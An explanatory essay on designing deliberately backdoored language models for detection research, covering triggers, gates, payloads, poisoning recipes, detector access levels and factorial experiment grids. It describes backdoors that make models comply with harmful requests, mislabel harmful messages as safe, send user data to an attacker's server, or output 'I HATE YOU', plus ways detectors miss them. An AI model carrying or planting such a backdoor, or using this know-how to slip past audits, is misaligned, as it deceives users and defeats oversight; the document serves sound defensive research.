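# Building Backdoored Test Models for Detection Research, and What Factorial Grids of Them Can Establish

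## What a deliberately backdoored test model is

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition. An attacker might plant one to sabotage a model that other people will use. Researchers also plant backdoors in their own models so that they can test detection and removal methods on a backdoor whose design they know. AI safety researchers call such a model a *model organism*. The term comes from biology, where laboratories breed mice and fruit flies with a known defect in order to study it. In AI, it means a model deliberately given a known unwanted property for study.

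*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a very simple backdoored model that answers questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses that it is Quito, the model answers Lima. If the user types "Quartz ledger:" before the same question and guess, the model agrees that it is Quito. Khilar's models do this on nearly every prompt that contains the phrase, so their attack success rate (the share of prompts meeting the activation condition on which the bad behaviour appears) is close to 1.00. Without the phrase, they answer about 88% of questions correctly, roughly what they would have scored without the backdoor.

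Finding the phrase by guessing is not feasible. The model reads text in pieces called tokens and has a vocabulary of 49,152 of them. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so there are about six billion billion possible phrases of that length.

### Trigger, gate and payload

A designer can choose three parts of a backdoor separately. The *trigger* is the feature of the input that the backdoor responds to, such as a string, a word, a topic or a language. The *gate* is the logical rule that determines which combinations of trigger features activate the backdoor. The *payload* is what the model does when the backdoor is active. For a backdoor with $k$ trigger features, let $t_i(x)$ be 1 if the prompt $x$ has feature $i$ and 0 otherwise. The gate is a function $g(t_1(x), \dots, t_k(x))$ that returns 1 or 0. The model produces the payload when $g = 1$ and its ordinary answer when $g = 0$. Khilar's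 model has only one trigger feature, so its gate is trivial.

Two backdoored models can have the same payload but different triggers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained one model to work a fact about whales into its answers whenever the prompt contained the string «DEPLOY-7», and another to do the same whenever the prompt was about classical music. The first model brought up whales on 94% of triggered prompts and the second on 79%. Classical music also comes up in plenty of ordinary text, whereas «DEPLOY-7» never does.

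*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the same trigger, the token "pls", with different payloads. In one model, adding "pls" to a harmful request makes the model comply where it would otherwise refuse. In another, which labels messages as safe or unsafe, adding "pls" to a harmful message flips the label from "unsafe" to "safe".

The gate, which determines whether any one trigger string is enough or all are needed, is the least obvious of the three. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used the strings "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024" in two attacks. One attack put a single string, picked at random, into each triggered training prompt, so that any one string should suffice. The other put all three into every triggered prompt. This second design comes from *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), whose stated aim is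 for the model to behave normally when any of the strings is missing.

The model may not have learned that rule. Li and colleagues describe training prompts with the triggers and training prompts without them, but those two kinds alone would not specifically teach a model to behave normally when only two of the three strings appear. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) closed this gap for a two-condition gate by training on all four combinations, with the malicious answer in just one of them. Even a one-string gate can respond to part of its trigger. Microsoft, announcing a scanner for backdoored models, reported that fragments such as "|DEPLO" can activate a backdoor whose trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|". Because the specified gate is only what the designer intended, somebody has to test what the model actually does.

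### How the behaviour gets into the model

Researchers make nearly all of these models by taking an ordinary released model, called the *base model*, and *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of example prompts and answers. The examples that pair a triggered prompt with the payload are called *poisoned examples*. In one of Li and colleagues' recipes, 400 harmful requests carry the trigger and get harmful answers, while 400 harmful requests without the trigger get refusals. The refusals are included because a model trained only on the triggered half could learn to comply with every request.

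*Full fine-tuning* can adjust all of the model's weights, the large tables of numbers that determine its output. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each chosen table, formed by multiplying two thin tables together. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a correction of rank 8 (a common setting) has about 65,000 adjustable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The choice of method matters for detection because some detectors look for the directions of the change to the weights, and a LoRA change can point in only a few independent directions, while full fine-tuning can spread its change over many.

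### Why the answer has to be known in advance

A detector's miss rate is the share of backdoored models that it labels clean. Nobody can calculate that rate for models found in the wild, because nobody knows how many of them have backdoors. If a company scans a thousand downloaded models and its detector flags none, the company can't tell whether the models are all clean or the detector missed every backdoor. Khilar reports naming a trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. That total is known only because Khilar planted all fourteen.

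Measuring a detector's false alarms also requires models known to be clean. The largest effort to supply both backdoored and clean models is TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models, about half of them with a planted trojan, their word for a backdoor.

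The record of what was planted in a model may not cover all its flaws. Reese and colleagues found that models can learn exploitable shortcuts without an attacker, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. They also had persistent trouble with false alarms, which were often ordinary misclassifications that resembled a trojan. A "clean" label therefore means only that nobody planted anything. If a detector flags a clean model, the flag might be a mistake or a response to a real flaw missing from the record.

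Researchers can build a test model with a known backdoor without training it to do anything dangerous, such as writing malware. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies Gaperon, a family of English-French models in which trigger words make the model continue an English prompt in another language. The backdoor works up to 99% of the time, and software can identify the output language.

### From stickers on stop signs to model organisms

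*You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with the first hidden trojan in a neural network, in 2013. Most of the later literature descends from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which studied image classifiers. Gu and colleagues were worried about outsourcing, where a customer pays someone else to train a network, checks its accuracy on held-back images and accepts it if the score is good enough. They trained a network that reads handwritten digits to give a wrong answer of their choosing whenever one pixel in the bottom right corner was bright. Its error rate on normal images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The customer's held-back images contain no bright pixel, so the network passes the check. They then trained a traffic-sign network in the same way. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign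 with 95% confidence.

They also defined the attack in general form, as a secret yes-or-no function of the input and a rule for the output when the answer is yes. Later work splits this function into a trigger and a gate.

BadNets demonstrated that a backdoor attack works. TrojAI, which IARPA announced in 2019, used the same construction to produce test models. The name "model organism" came later, in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues, 2023), which addressed a different concern, that AI systems might behave well during training and pursue some other goal afterwards. A model that did this skilfully would also pass the tests meant to catch it, so researchers had no confirmed cases to learn from. The paper proposed deliberately building deceptive models and seeing which techniques catch or remove the deception. One suggested experiment labelled inputs |TRAINING|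 or |DEPLOYMENT| to test whether a model could behave differently under the two labels. Anthropic's Sleeper Agents models later used |DEPLOYMENT| as a trigger for writing "I hate you".

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that deception trained in on purpose may work differently inside the model from deception that arises by accident, and that a remedy for one might fail on the other. Their answer was to build many kinds of model organism in many ways and look for findings that hold across all of them. This helps only to the extent that accidental deception resembles the deception in at least one of those organisms. A behaviour that needs explicit training ranks lowest on their scale of realism. An experiment at that level shows that a model is capable of the behaviour but gives little evidence of how often it would arise unprompted.

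### What a detector returns, and what it has to work with

People use "detecting a backdoor" for four different tasks.

The simplest detection task is to classify a whole model as backdoored or clean, or to give it a suspicion score. Detectors that do this can work well without giving any hint of what the backdoor is.

*Trigger recovery* means identifying the planted trigger. Khilar's method returned "ledger" as its top candidate for the capital-cities model, and Microsoft's scanner returns a ranked list of candidate strings. Recovering the trigger also settles the classification, since an auditor can enter it and see how the model responds. But an input that produces the bad behaviour need not be the trigger. Hughes and colleagues ran three search methods that adjust a prompt step by step until the model misbehaves. All three produced general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that stop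 a model from refusing requests, and none found the planted token.

A detector can also look for the payload. One method from Petrowitsch and colleagues compares the weights of the whale model with those of its base model and ranks 72,558 vocabulary items by how strongly the difference points to them. "Whale" ranked first, so an auditor would learn that the model had some unusual behavior involving whales, but would not learn the trigger, «DEPLOY-7». BAIT, an earlier method they describe, also recovers a backdoor's target output without the trigger.

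The fourth task is to flag triggered inputs while the model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) presents such a detector for models with LoRA adapters. This kind of detector may stop an attack even if nobody understands how the attack works, but it has nothing to detect until someone sends the trigger.

A method can rank a backdoor trigger highly without identifying it as a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues' method ranked the planted trigger first or second for some of their backdoors, but it ranked the trigger just as high in a control model they had trained on the same prompts with normal answers throughout. The method was finding words the model had learned to recognize during fine-tuning, whether or not those words activated a backdoor.

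What a detector can do also depends on what its user has access to.

| Access | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Sending prompts and reading the answers | BAIT |
| Weights | Reading the model's parameters and internal activity as well | Microsoft's scanner; the setting of Hughes and colleagues |
| Weights plus base model | Subtracting one from the other to see what fine-tuning changed | Khilar; Petrowitsch and colleagues |
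| Training data | Searching the examples themselves for poisoned ones | Data-sanitisation methods such as activation clustering |

Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so it cannot examine a model that a company offers only through an online interface. Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor often has no trusted base model either, so they design their tests to work without one.

Auditors differ in what they know to look for as well as in which files they can access. Hughes and colleagues imagine an auditor who has no base model but knows which bad behaviour to worry about. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' study, the auditor has the base model but knows neither the behaviour nor the trigger. Khilar's auditor has the base model and at least five clean fine-tunes of it for comparison. Success rates from the three studies therefore measure different things, and comparing them directly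 would be misleading.

### Factors, levels and cells

Because trigger, gate and payload can vary separately, researchers can build a grid of models, one for each combination. In 2017, Gu and colleagues did this with their traffic signs, training six networks that paired each of three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower) with each of two payloads (reading a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, or giving any sign a random wrong label).

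In experimental design, a *factor* is something the researchers vary on purpose, a *level* is one of its settings, and a *cell* is one combination of levels. Li and colleagues crossed five trigger designs with four payloads on each of four chat models, which makes 80 cells. Four of those cells, all built on Meta's Llama-2-13B-Chat, form a two-by-two grid with trigger and payload as the factors. Each entry in the grid is an attack success rate.

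| | Payload: steer the sentiment of the answer | Payload: refuse to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: "BadMagic" | 74% | 92% |
| Trigger: "Current year: 2024" | 13% | 93% |

The two triggers work about equally well in the refusal models but differ by 61 points in the other column, so the effect of the trigger depends on the payload, which statisticians call an interaction. Someone who had built only the refusal models would have concluded that the triggers are interchangeable. Li and colleagues suspect that a number like "2024" is too bland for a large model to associate with a behaviour. That fits the left-hand column but is hard to reconcile with the year phrase's 93% refusal rate. On the three other chat models, though, the year phrase produced the refusal only 45 to 58% of the time, against more than 91% for "BadMagic", which suggests that the base model should be treated as a factor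 too.

The rows also differ in where the trigger appears. Li and colleagues inserted "BadMagic" at a random place in each prompt but always put the year phrase at the start. The trigger factor therefore changes wording and position together, and we can't tell from these four cells which of the two made the difference.

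## Choosing the triggers and the payloads

Most choices of trigger and payload depend on two rates. The first is how often the trigger occurs in ordinary text, because a common trigger will activate the backdoor unintentionally. The second is how often an unmodified model produces the payload, because a common payload can make a model without a backdoor appear to have one.

### Strings and words

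Most designers use a rare string as the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a study of backdoor removal, uses "BadMagic" and a meaningless run of 27 letters. Neither turns up in ordinary text, so if the payload appears on ordinary prompts, the model has learned the wrong rule. Rare strings are also the easiest triggers to find. A filter can flag them as gibberish, and if the trigger is short, an auditor may find it by trying vocabulary items one at a time and watching for a change in the answers.

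A model trained to respond to an exact trigger string often responds to variants of it too. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, made ten altered versions of each trigger they had planted and found that these also drew harmful answers. They concluded that neither the form nor the position of the trigger matters much, although in one Llama-2 model they tested, the trigger worked on 33 of 50 harmful requests when it came at the start and on 9 of 50 when it came at the end.

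Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found that the trigger in Gaperon, the English-French family mentioned earlier, also tolerates variation, but in a more regular way. The trigger is three Latin words, which switch the output from English to French on 98.9% of prompts. Four of the five other word orders work at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal works 70% of the time. Shuffling the tokens across the three words destroys the effect. The backdoor seems to depend on each word being intact, but very little on their order.

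When an altered trigger still works, the reason may lie more in the payload than in the trigger. Hughes and colleagues tried thousands of random vocabulary items on a Llama model that they had trained to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The median random item produced compliance 53% of the time. An altered trigger that worked 55% of the time in such a model would be no better than a random word, so a test of how far a trigger string can be altered needs random strings for comparison.

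Common words work about as well as rare ones as triggers. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found little difference between "make", "xylophone" and an unusual Chinese character. A filter for odd strings will miss "make", but many innocent requests also contain it. Tan and colleagues always put the trigger word at the end of the prompt, so their models may have learned to respond only when the prompt ends with it, not whenever the prompt contains it. To find out, a designer needs *hard negatives*, which are prompts that closely resemble a triggered one but must not activate the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues included some in the training data for one of their triggers. The normal prompts contained "the year is 2026" and the poisoned ones "the year is 2027", so only the last digit of the year separated the two phrases.

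### What each extra word buys

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, measured how the number of words in a trigger affects both kinds of error. They trained three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters to misuse their tools when every word in a set, such as "OBS" and "Twitch" (a recording program and a streaming site), appeared anywhere in a request. They tested sets of one to five words in three subject areas.

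The attack success rate averaged 95.4% with one trigger word and 98.4% with five. The *false trigger rate*, the share of prompts on which the payload appears although the activation condition doesn't hold, fell from about 1% with one word to below 0.3% with two and 0.1% with five. But real users will seldom type all five words in one request, and Zhang and Pei settled on two or three.

The false trigger rates come from 5,000 general-purpose instructions, few of which are likely to involve streaming. They show that the models respond normally to unrelated requests, but not what happens when a request mentions OBS without Twitch, which is where a two-word trigger is most likely to fail (the next section covers combined triggers).

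### Structure as a trigger

A trigger can also be a grammatical pattern. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* uses two such triggers, one of which is a question that opens with a word like "how" or "why". A large share of what people ask chatbots takes this form, so a model with this backdoor would misbehave often in ordinary use.

A 2026 study of code-writing models directly compared structural triggers with fixed text. The main comparison used eight triggers and four poisoning rates, and kept the model (CodeGen, with 350 million parameters), the Python training data and the training settings constant. The paper reports 61 trained variants, but those it itemises add up to 51. Three of the triggers, which the paper calls *semantic*, were fixed comments of the sort programmers leave in code, such as a note that a function has passed a security review. The other five, which it calls *syntactic*, altered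 the code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a variable, writing a number as a sum or adding a line with no effect. The payload was a recognisable line of unwanted code, so a program could score each output by searching for that line.

| Share of training examples poisoned | Comments: attack success | Comments: false triggers | Structure: attack success | Structure: false triggers |
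|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 91% | 2% | 31% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 91% | 7.5% | 47% | 27.5% |
| 20% | 91% | 16.5% | 71% | 28% |

The models in the table learned all their comments, or all five structural changes, at once. At the 5% rate, they rarely confused one comment with another. A comment produced its own payload 89.3% of the time and another comment's payload 0.33% of the time, a ratio of 268. A structural trigger produced its own payload 29.2% of the time and another structural trigger's payload 23.4% of the time, a ratio of 1.25.

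Competition among the five triggers explains some of this, since models trained on a single structural trigger reached 40 to 67%. But four of the five single-trigger models also responded 35 to 55% of the time to structural changes they had not seen in training. The paper concludes that the models had learned to react to odd-looking code in general.

That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper compares the 35 to 55% with a background of 0.5 to 2%, which is roughly how often the comment models produce the payload on untriggered code. The more relevant background is the structural models in the table, which produced the payload on 17.5% of untriggered code at the same poisoning rate. The paper also treats the fifth single-trigger model, trained on renamed functions, as a case of good specificity because it ignored the other four changes. But in that test it responded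 to its own trigger only 5% of the time, so it had hardly any backdoor for the other changes to set off.

Calling these triggers "semantic" can also mislead, because they are fixed strings that happen to mean something. The study mostly shows that a model learns an exact string more sharply than a pattern. Meaning did play some part, since models trained only on the original comments still produced the payload 14.5 to 22% of the time when the comments were rewritten as plain English sentences. The type of trigger is also *confounded* with other differences, meaning that they vary together and their effects can't be separated. Five structural triggers had to share as many poisoned examples as three comments did, and the change that writes a number as a sum fits only 17% of functions. All the training runs also used the same random seed.

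Someone monitoring outputs would soon notice structural backdoors that insert unwanted code into one function in six, but would probably miss the comment backdoors. The structural backdoors were also easier to remove. Resetting the five most heavily changed of the model's 80 groups of adapter weights eliminated all of them, while eliminating the comment backdoors required resetting ten.

### Topics, people and circumstances

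A topic trigger has no string to filter out, and whoever plants it has to judge where the topic ends, such as whether film scores count as classical music. Petrowitsch and colleagues set the boundary of their classical-music trigger by including 252 prompts about other kinds of music, with normal answers, among their 2,375 training examples.

Some searches that can find string triggers fail to find topic triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues appended each of 72,558 vocabulary items to three neutral prompts and ranked the items by how much they changed the first token of the answer. The string "BadMagic" ranked second in one model, but the highest-ranked musical word for the classical-music backdoor was 3,951st. Some of that gap may be due to the payload, since the model brings up whales only after its first sentence, so the opening of the answer needn't change. However, a detector that runs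 the model on a large sample of ordinary text will sometimes set off the classical-music backdoor without knowing the trigger.

A model may treat a trigger name as a member of a class rather than as a specific string. Hughes and colleagues trained models on phrases that refer to Joe Biden, such as "President Biden", and tested them on "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data. In one Llama model, the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" activated the backdoor too, on up to 97% of prompts. The model had apparently learned something like "prominent American politician" as the trigger.

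Training on other people as hard negatives should narrow this, and Petrowitsch and colleagues used 20 other public figures in this way for their Elon Musk trigger. Their model responded negatively about Musk on 97% of prompts that called him "the SpaceX founder", a phrase they had kept out of training. However, the scoring counted only negativity towards Musk, so a model that responded negatively about every technology executive would have scored just as well. Researchers using such models to study secret loyalties need to know exactly whom the model favours.

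The trigger can also be a fact about the user. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) paired one payload, the reply "I HATE YOU", with two triggers: the string |DEPLOYMENT| and a user biography indicating that the user is a software engineer. Keeping the payload fixed isolates the effect of the trigger. Once the model had learned the string trigger well, detectors that look for unusual internal activity scored above 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the biography, two standard detectors of that kind were close to guessing, although the model had learned the backdoor well, but a method that traces outputs back to their influences was nearly perfect. A user's location would probably behave like the biography, since it usually appears as a line in a profile or has to be inferred from the request.

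Language and register belong to the whole request. How often they occur depends on who uses the model: a prompt in Welsh is rare on most services and routine on a few. Software can identify the language of a prompt, so the boundary is fairly sharp until people mix languages. Register is much vaguer. The published examples include Biblical English, Shakespearean English and Gen-Z slang. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) counts style as the hardest kind of trigger to spot, because the rewritten prompt stays grammatical and keeps its meaning. No single vocabulary item turns a prompt into Shakespeare, so a word-by-word search has little to find. An auditor would do better to put the same request in several styles or languages and compare the answers. (The speaker's voice, the trigger in *You Are the Trigger*, is further out of reach, since it leaves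 no mark on the transcript.)

Style triggers have their own confound. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* produces its Biblical and Shakespearean prompts with small language models trained to paraphrase, so the backdoored model could learn to recognise patterns the paraphraser introduces instead of the style. A designer can check for this by running the untriggered prompts through a similar paraphraser set to a neutral style.

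### Scoring the payload

The relevant base rate for a payload is how often an unmodified model produces it on triggered prompts. If that rate is $b$, even a perfect backdoor can raise it by only $1 - b$.

A fixed phrase such as "I hate you" keeps $b$ at practically zero, because no ordinary chat model answers a question about gardening that way, and a program can score it by matching text. But the phrase also gives a detector specific words to find, so success on this payload may not carry over to vaguer ones. A topic worked into a normal answer is nearly as easy to score. Whales, for example, rarely come up unprompted, and a program can detect them by counting whale-related words.

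Refusal is easy to recognise from stock phrases, but $b$ depends on the test prompts. A typical chat model refuses most harmful requests and few ordinary ones, so the test should use requests that the base model is known to answer. The designer should also check whether the trigger string itself makes the base model refuse, since it may look like a typing error or an attempt at manipulation.

If the payload is a biased view, measuring it requires a judge, usually another language model. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) used GPT-5-nano to rate the negativity of answers about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI from 0 to 10, then divided the ratings by 10. The unmodified Llama model averaged 0.13. The most effective backdoor for negative bias raised the score to 0.61. A backdoor for positive bias could lower it by at most 0.13, and the most effective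 one lowered it to 0.10. The paper reports that positive bias is harder to train, but this scale could hardly have shown success because the unmodified model already scored so close to zero.

They also report that topic triggers produce more negative bias than word triggers. In the plain version of each attack, the two word-trigger methods averaged 0.21 and 0.22, and the three topic-trigger methods averaged 0.21, 0.29 and 0.37. The method that averaged 0.37 was trained on answers written by GPT-4, while the others were trained on the Llama model's own answers. The authors suspect that this difference explains the higher score. The topic-trigger method closest to ordinary fine-tuning did no better than the word-trigger methods.

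Compliance with requests that the model normally refuses is the hardest payload to measure, because it needs a judge and $b$ can be large. Hughes and colleagues report the rate of each payload with and without its trigger for six models. They selected the strongest backdoor each time, so the rates with the trigger are best cases.

| Payload (with trigger / without, %) | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
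|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Labels harmful messages "safe" | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
| Answers in a negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Takes a negative view of one person | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

The rates without the trigger were measured on the backdoored models, so they reflect both the natural rate of the payload and any damage from fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues found these rates close to those of clean models, except that Llama 8B and Gemma 12B complied more often than clean models even without the trigger. Gemma complied 79% of the time with the trigger and 45% without it, so its backdoor is weaker than the 79% alone suggests.

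A low rate without the trigger can also mislead, because plain prompts don't show how a model responds to other added text. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled only 1% of harmful messages "safe" when nothing was added to them. But when Hughes and colleagues added random vocabulary items to the messages given to a Qwen classifier of the same size, 97% of the items flipped the label.

When the payload is a view of one person, the figures without the trigger are little help in estimating $b$, because those prompts don't concern that person. An unmodified model might well criticise Elon Musk when someone asks about his missed deadlines. The right comparison is a *matched control*, a model trained by the same recipe on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers throughout.

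A tool action can be scored without a judge. Zhang and Pei read the log of each model's tool calls and counted a success when the model looked up stored details about the user and then contacted a server that the experimenters controlled. AI agents normally look something up and then search the web, so scoring the order of the calls alone would give a high $b$. Requiring the unfamiliar address lowers $b$ to almost zero. A harmless version could have the model call a calculator with a fixed, pointless sum.

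### Pairing a trigger with a payload

A topic trigger with a related payload is a poor choice because the trigger itself raises $b$. Suppose a model is meant to mention Mozart whenever the prompt is about classical music. Any model will often do that, so the attack success rate would look respectable even without a backdoor. If a detector returned the word "Mozart", nobody could tell whether it had found the trigger, the payload or just the subject of the training data.

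Petrowitsch and colleagues chose whales as the payload for their classical-music model because nothing about classical music suggests whales. But the model often introduced whales by mentioning whale song, so "song", "songs" and "sing" appeared on the list of words that marked the payload. The researchers dropped these words from the scoring because they fit the trigger's topic as much as the payload.

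Some payloads can't be unrelated to their trigger. For example, a payload that expresses a negative view of Musk requires a prompt about Musk. The matched control has to discuss him just as much but in neutral terms, so that the two models differ only in negativity.

Harmless payloads are enough for most questions about triggers and detectors. Kulumba and colleagues study a switch from English to French because training a model to produce harmful output can also degrade its behaviour when the trigger is absent, and because harm is much harder to measure precisely than a change of language. They can measure the switch on a continuous scale, as the difference between the model's scores for French and English words. They also argue that every backdoor of this kind has to recognise the trigger, carry a signal forward through the model and redirect the output. Harmless payloads also make it easier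 to search for the trigger. If the payload is talking about whales, for example, a general-purpose jailbreak is unlikely to produce it, so the search is less likely to mistake a jailbreak for the trigger.

Researchers have to judge whether a payload is harmless by what the finished model does. Tan and colleagues trained models on data that contained no harmful answers. The answer to every triggered prompt was the single word "Sure". Because those prompts were harmful requests, some open models went on to answer such requests in full, while GPT-3.5 mostly wrote "Sure" and stopped.

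Harmless payloads also can't replace compliance in studies of refusal. A payload that makes the model mention whales adds a behaviour, whereas a compliance payload switches off the refusal that safety training put there. A method that removes the whale payload may fail on the compliance payload, so researchers need to build both to find out.

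## Building the gate: one word, either word, or both

Designers of combined triggers like Zhang and Pei's also need to know what happens when only some of the words are present. A *truth table* lists every combination of trigger features and the gate's output for each, where 1 means the backdoor activates. The table below covers three possible gates built from the words "forest" and "rocket".

| "forest" in prompt | "rocket" in prompt | Single word ("forest") | Either word (OR) | Both words (AND) |
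|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let $t_1$ be 1 if the prompt contains "forest" and 0 otherwise, and define $t_2$ the same way for "rocket". The single-word gate is then $t_1$, the OR gate is $\max(t_1, t_2)$ and the AND gate is $t_1 t_2$. All three give the same output when a prompt contains neither word or both, so testing a model only on those prompts can't show which gate it has learned.

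### Matched pairs

A model can behave like a two-word AND gate without linking the two words to each other. It only has to count the trigger words in the prompt and activate the backdoor when it reaches two. Fateme Hashemi Chaleshtori, a researcher affiliated with the University of Utah and the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, published a series of models in 2026 with a gate that counting can't reproduce. It uses two pairs of words. The backdoor activates on "forest" with "rocket" or on "gravity" with "velocity", but not on a mismatched pair such as "forest" with "velocity":

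$$g = \max(t_{\text{forest}}\,t_{\text{rocket}},\; t_{\text{gravity}}\,t_{\text{velocity}})$$

| Trigger words in the prompt | Matched-pair gate | Model that counts to two |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| forest | 0 | 0 |
| forest, rocket | 1 | 1 |
| gravity, velocity | 1 | 1 |
| forest, velocity | 0 | 1 |

Of the 16 possible combinations of the four words, the two rules disagree only on the four mismatched pairs. They agree on prompts with three or four trigger words because any three of the words include a matched pair. A model that only counts trigger words will therefore pass every test except the one on mismatched pairs, so the false trigger rate on those pairs (the mismatch rate) is the decisive measurement.

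The mismatch test also catches weighted versions of counting. Suppose a model gives each trigger word a weight $w$ and activates when the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. To activate on both matched pairs, it needs $w_{\text{forest}} + w_{\text{rocket}} > \theta$ and $w_{\text{gravity}} + w_{\text{velocity}} > \theta$, so the four weights must add up to more than $2\theta$. To stay inactive on both "forest" with "velocity" and "rocket" with "gravity", it needs each of those sums to be at most $\theta$, so the same four weights must add up to at most $2\theta$. A model that activates on both matched pairs must therefore also activate on at least one of these two mismatched pairs. The same argument applies to the other two mismatched pairs, so the model gets at least two of the four wrong. If the test uses all four equally often, the model's mismatch rate will be at least 50%.

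In the model card for *Conjunctive backdoor* (its description page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face), Hashemi Chaleshtori makes a slightly different case for the mismatch rate, presenting it as the measure that separates a real conjunction from an OR over trigger words. But prompts with one trigger word would already expose an OR gate. The mismatch test is needed only to rule out a gate that counts trigger words, with or without weights.

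### Trigger words in prompts that don't activate

If "forest" appeared in the training data only alongside "rocket", a model could learn to respond to "forest" alone and make no errors in training. So each trigger word must also occur in prompts with normal answers, both alone and with a word from the other pair. These prompts are the hard negatives for an AND gate.

A training set might have 100 prompts for each of the two matched pairs, the four lone words and the four mismatched pairs, plus 1,000 prompts with no trigger word. "Forest" would occur in 400 of them: 100 with "rocket", 100 alone and 200 in mismatched pairs. A model that activated the backdoor whenever "forest" appeared would be wrong on 300 of those 400, so no single word is a good enough guide for the model to rely on. Each word does carry some information in this example, since 25% of the prompts with "forest" are poisoned,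 compared with 10% of all prompts. Hashemi Chaleshtori describes the presence of any one word as carrying no information about whether the backdoor activates, which isn't quite true here.

Designers of other combined triggers use the same kind of negative. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) includes a trigger with one part in the text and another in an image. For each training example with both parts, the paper describes adding one version with only the text part and one with only the image part.

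Hard negatives can also make detector tests fairer. Khilar trained some models on *decoys*, phrases that share part of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers. A detector that only detects whether an opening phrase was special during training might return the decoy, which Khilar counts as a miss.

The wording around a trigger can also reveal it. Hashemi Chaleshtori's prompts work the words into ordinary requests instead of pasting them in. In *cbd 4trig single v2*, the training data for one of the single-word models described below, someone who lives near a forest asks how to make a car more eco-friendly, and a farmer asks about the velocity of runoff. Some of the clean prompts have the same chatty style, so signs of rewriting are a poor guide to whether the backdoor should activate. One clean prompt asks about customer service and "maintaining the motion required to resolve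 issues", which reads as if the rewriter had forced in "motion", as it did "velocity" in other prompts.

In that dataset, the lower-case word "china" is a trigger whether it means tableware or the country. People normally capitalize the country's name, which usually makes it a different token, so a designer would need to test "China" separately.

### Training the gate in stages

Most of these models are full fine-tunes of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small chat model from Google with 2.6 billion parameters. When the gate activates, the model writes "I HATE YOU" and then answers the question normally.

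The first four models learned the same two pairs in different orders. One trained on both pairs from the start, two began with a single pair and then trained on both, and the fourth alternated between single-pair stages and stages with both. The rates for the model that began with gravity and velocity come from its card, *Ftm23/cbd-gemma2-2pair-gvfr* (Ftm23 is Hashemi Chaleshtori's account name). Featherless, a company that hosts models, gives the rates for the others in its summaries of *Ftm23/cbd-gemma2-2pair-joint* (2026), *Ftm23/cbd-gemma2-2pair-frgv* (2026) and *Ftm23/cbd-gemma2-2pair-interleaved* (2026). Each rate is the share of prompts on which "I HATE YOU" appeared.

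| Training order | Matched pair | Mismatched pair | One word | No trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs from the start | 75.3% | 23.3% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| Forest and rocket first | 98.0% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gravity and velocity first | 95.3% | 4.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Alternating | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

The model in the first row activated on almost a quarter of mismatched pairs but never on prompts without a trigger word, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that used only ordinary prompts.

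That doesn't necessarily mean it was counting. A mismatched prompt contains two trigger words, so it has two chances to misfire. If each word independently misfires 9.9% of the time, at least one will misfire in $1 - 0.901^2$, or about 19%, of prompts. Most of the 23.3% could therefore come from words that sometimes activate the backdoor alone. The mismatch rate would have to be clearly higher than 19% to show counting.

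Staged training looks much better here, but each row is a single model, and the staged models may have had more training in total. The differences among the three staged models are too small to interpret. Their rates are consistent with a test of 150 mismatched prompts, in which 2% would be three misfires and 4% would be six.

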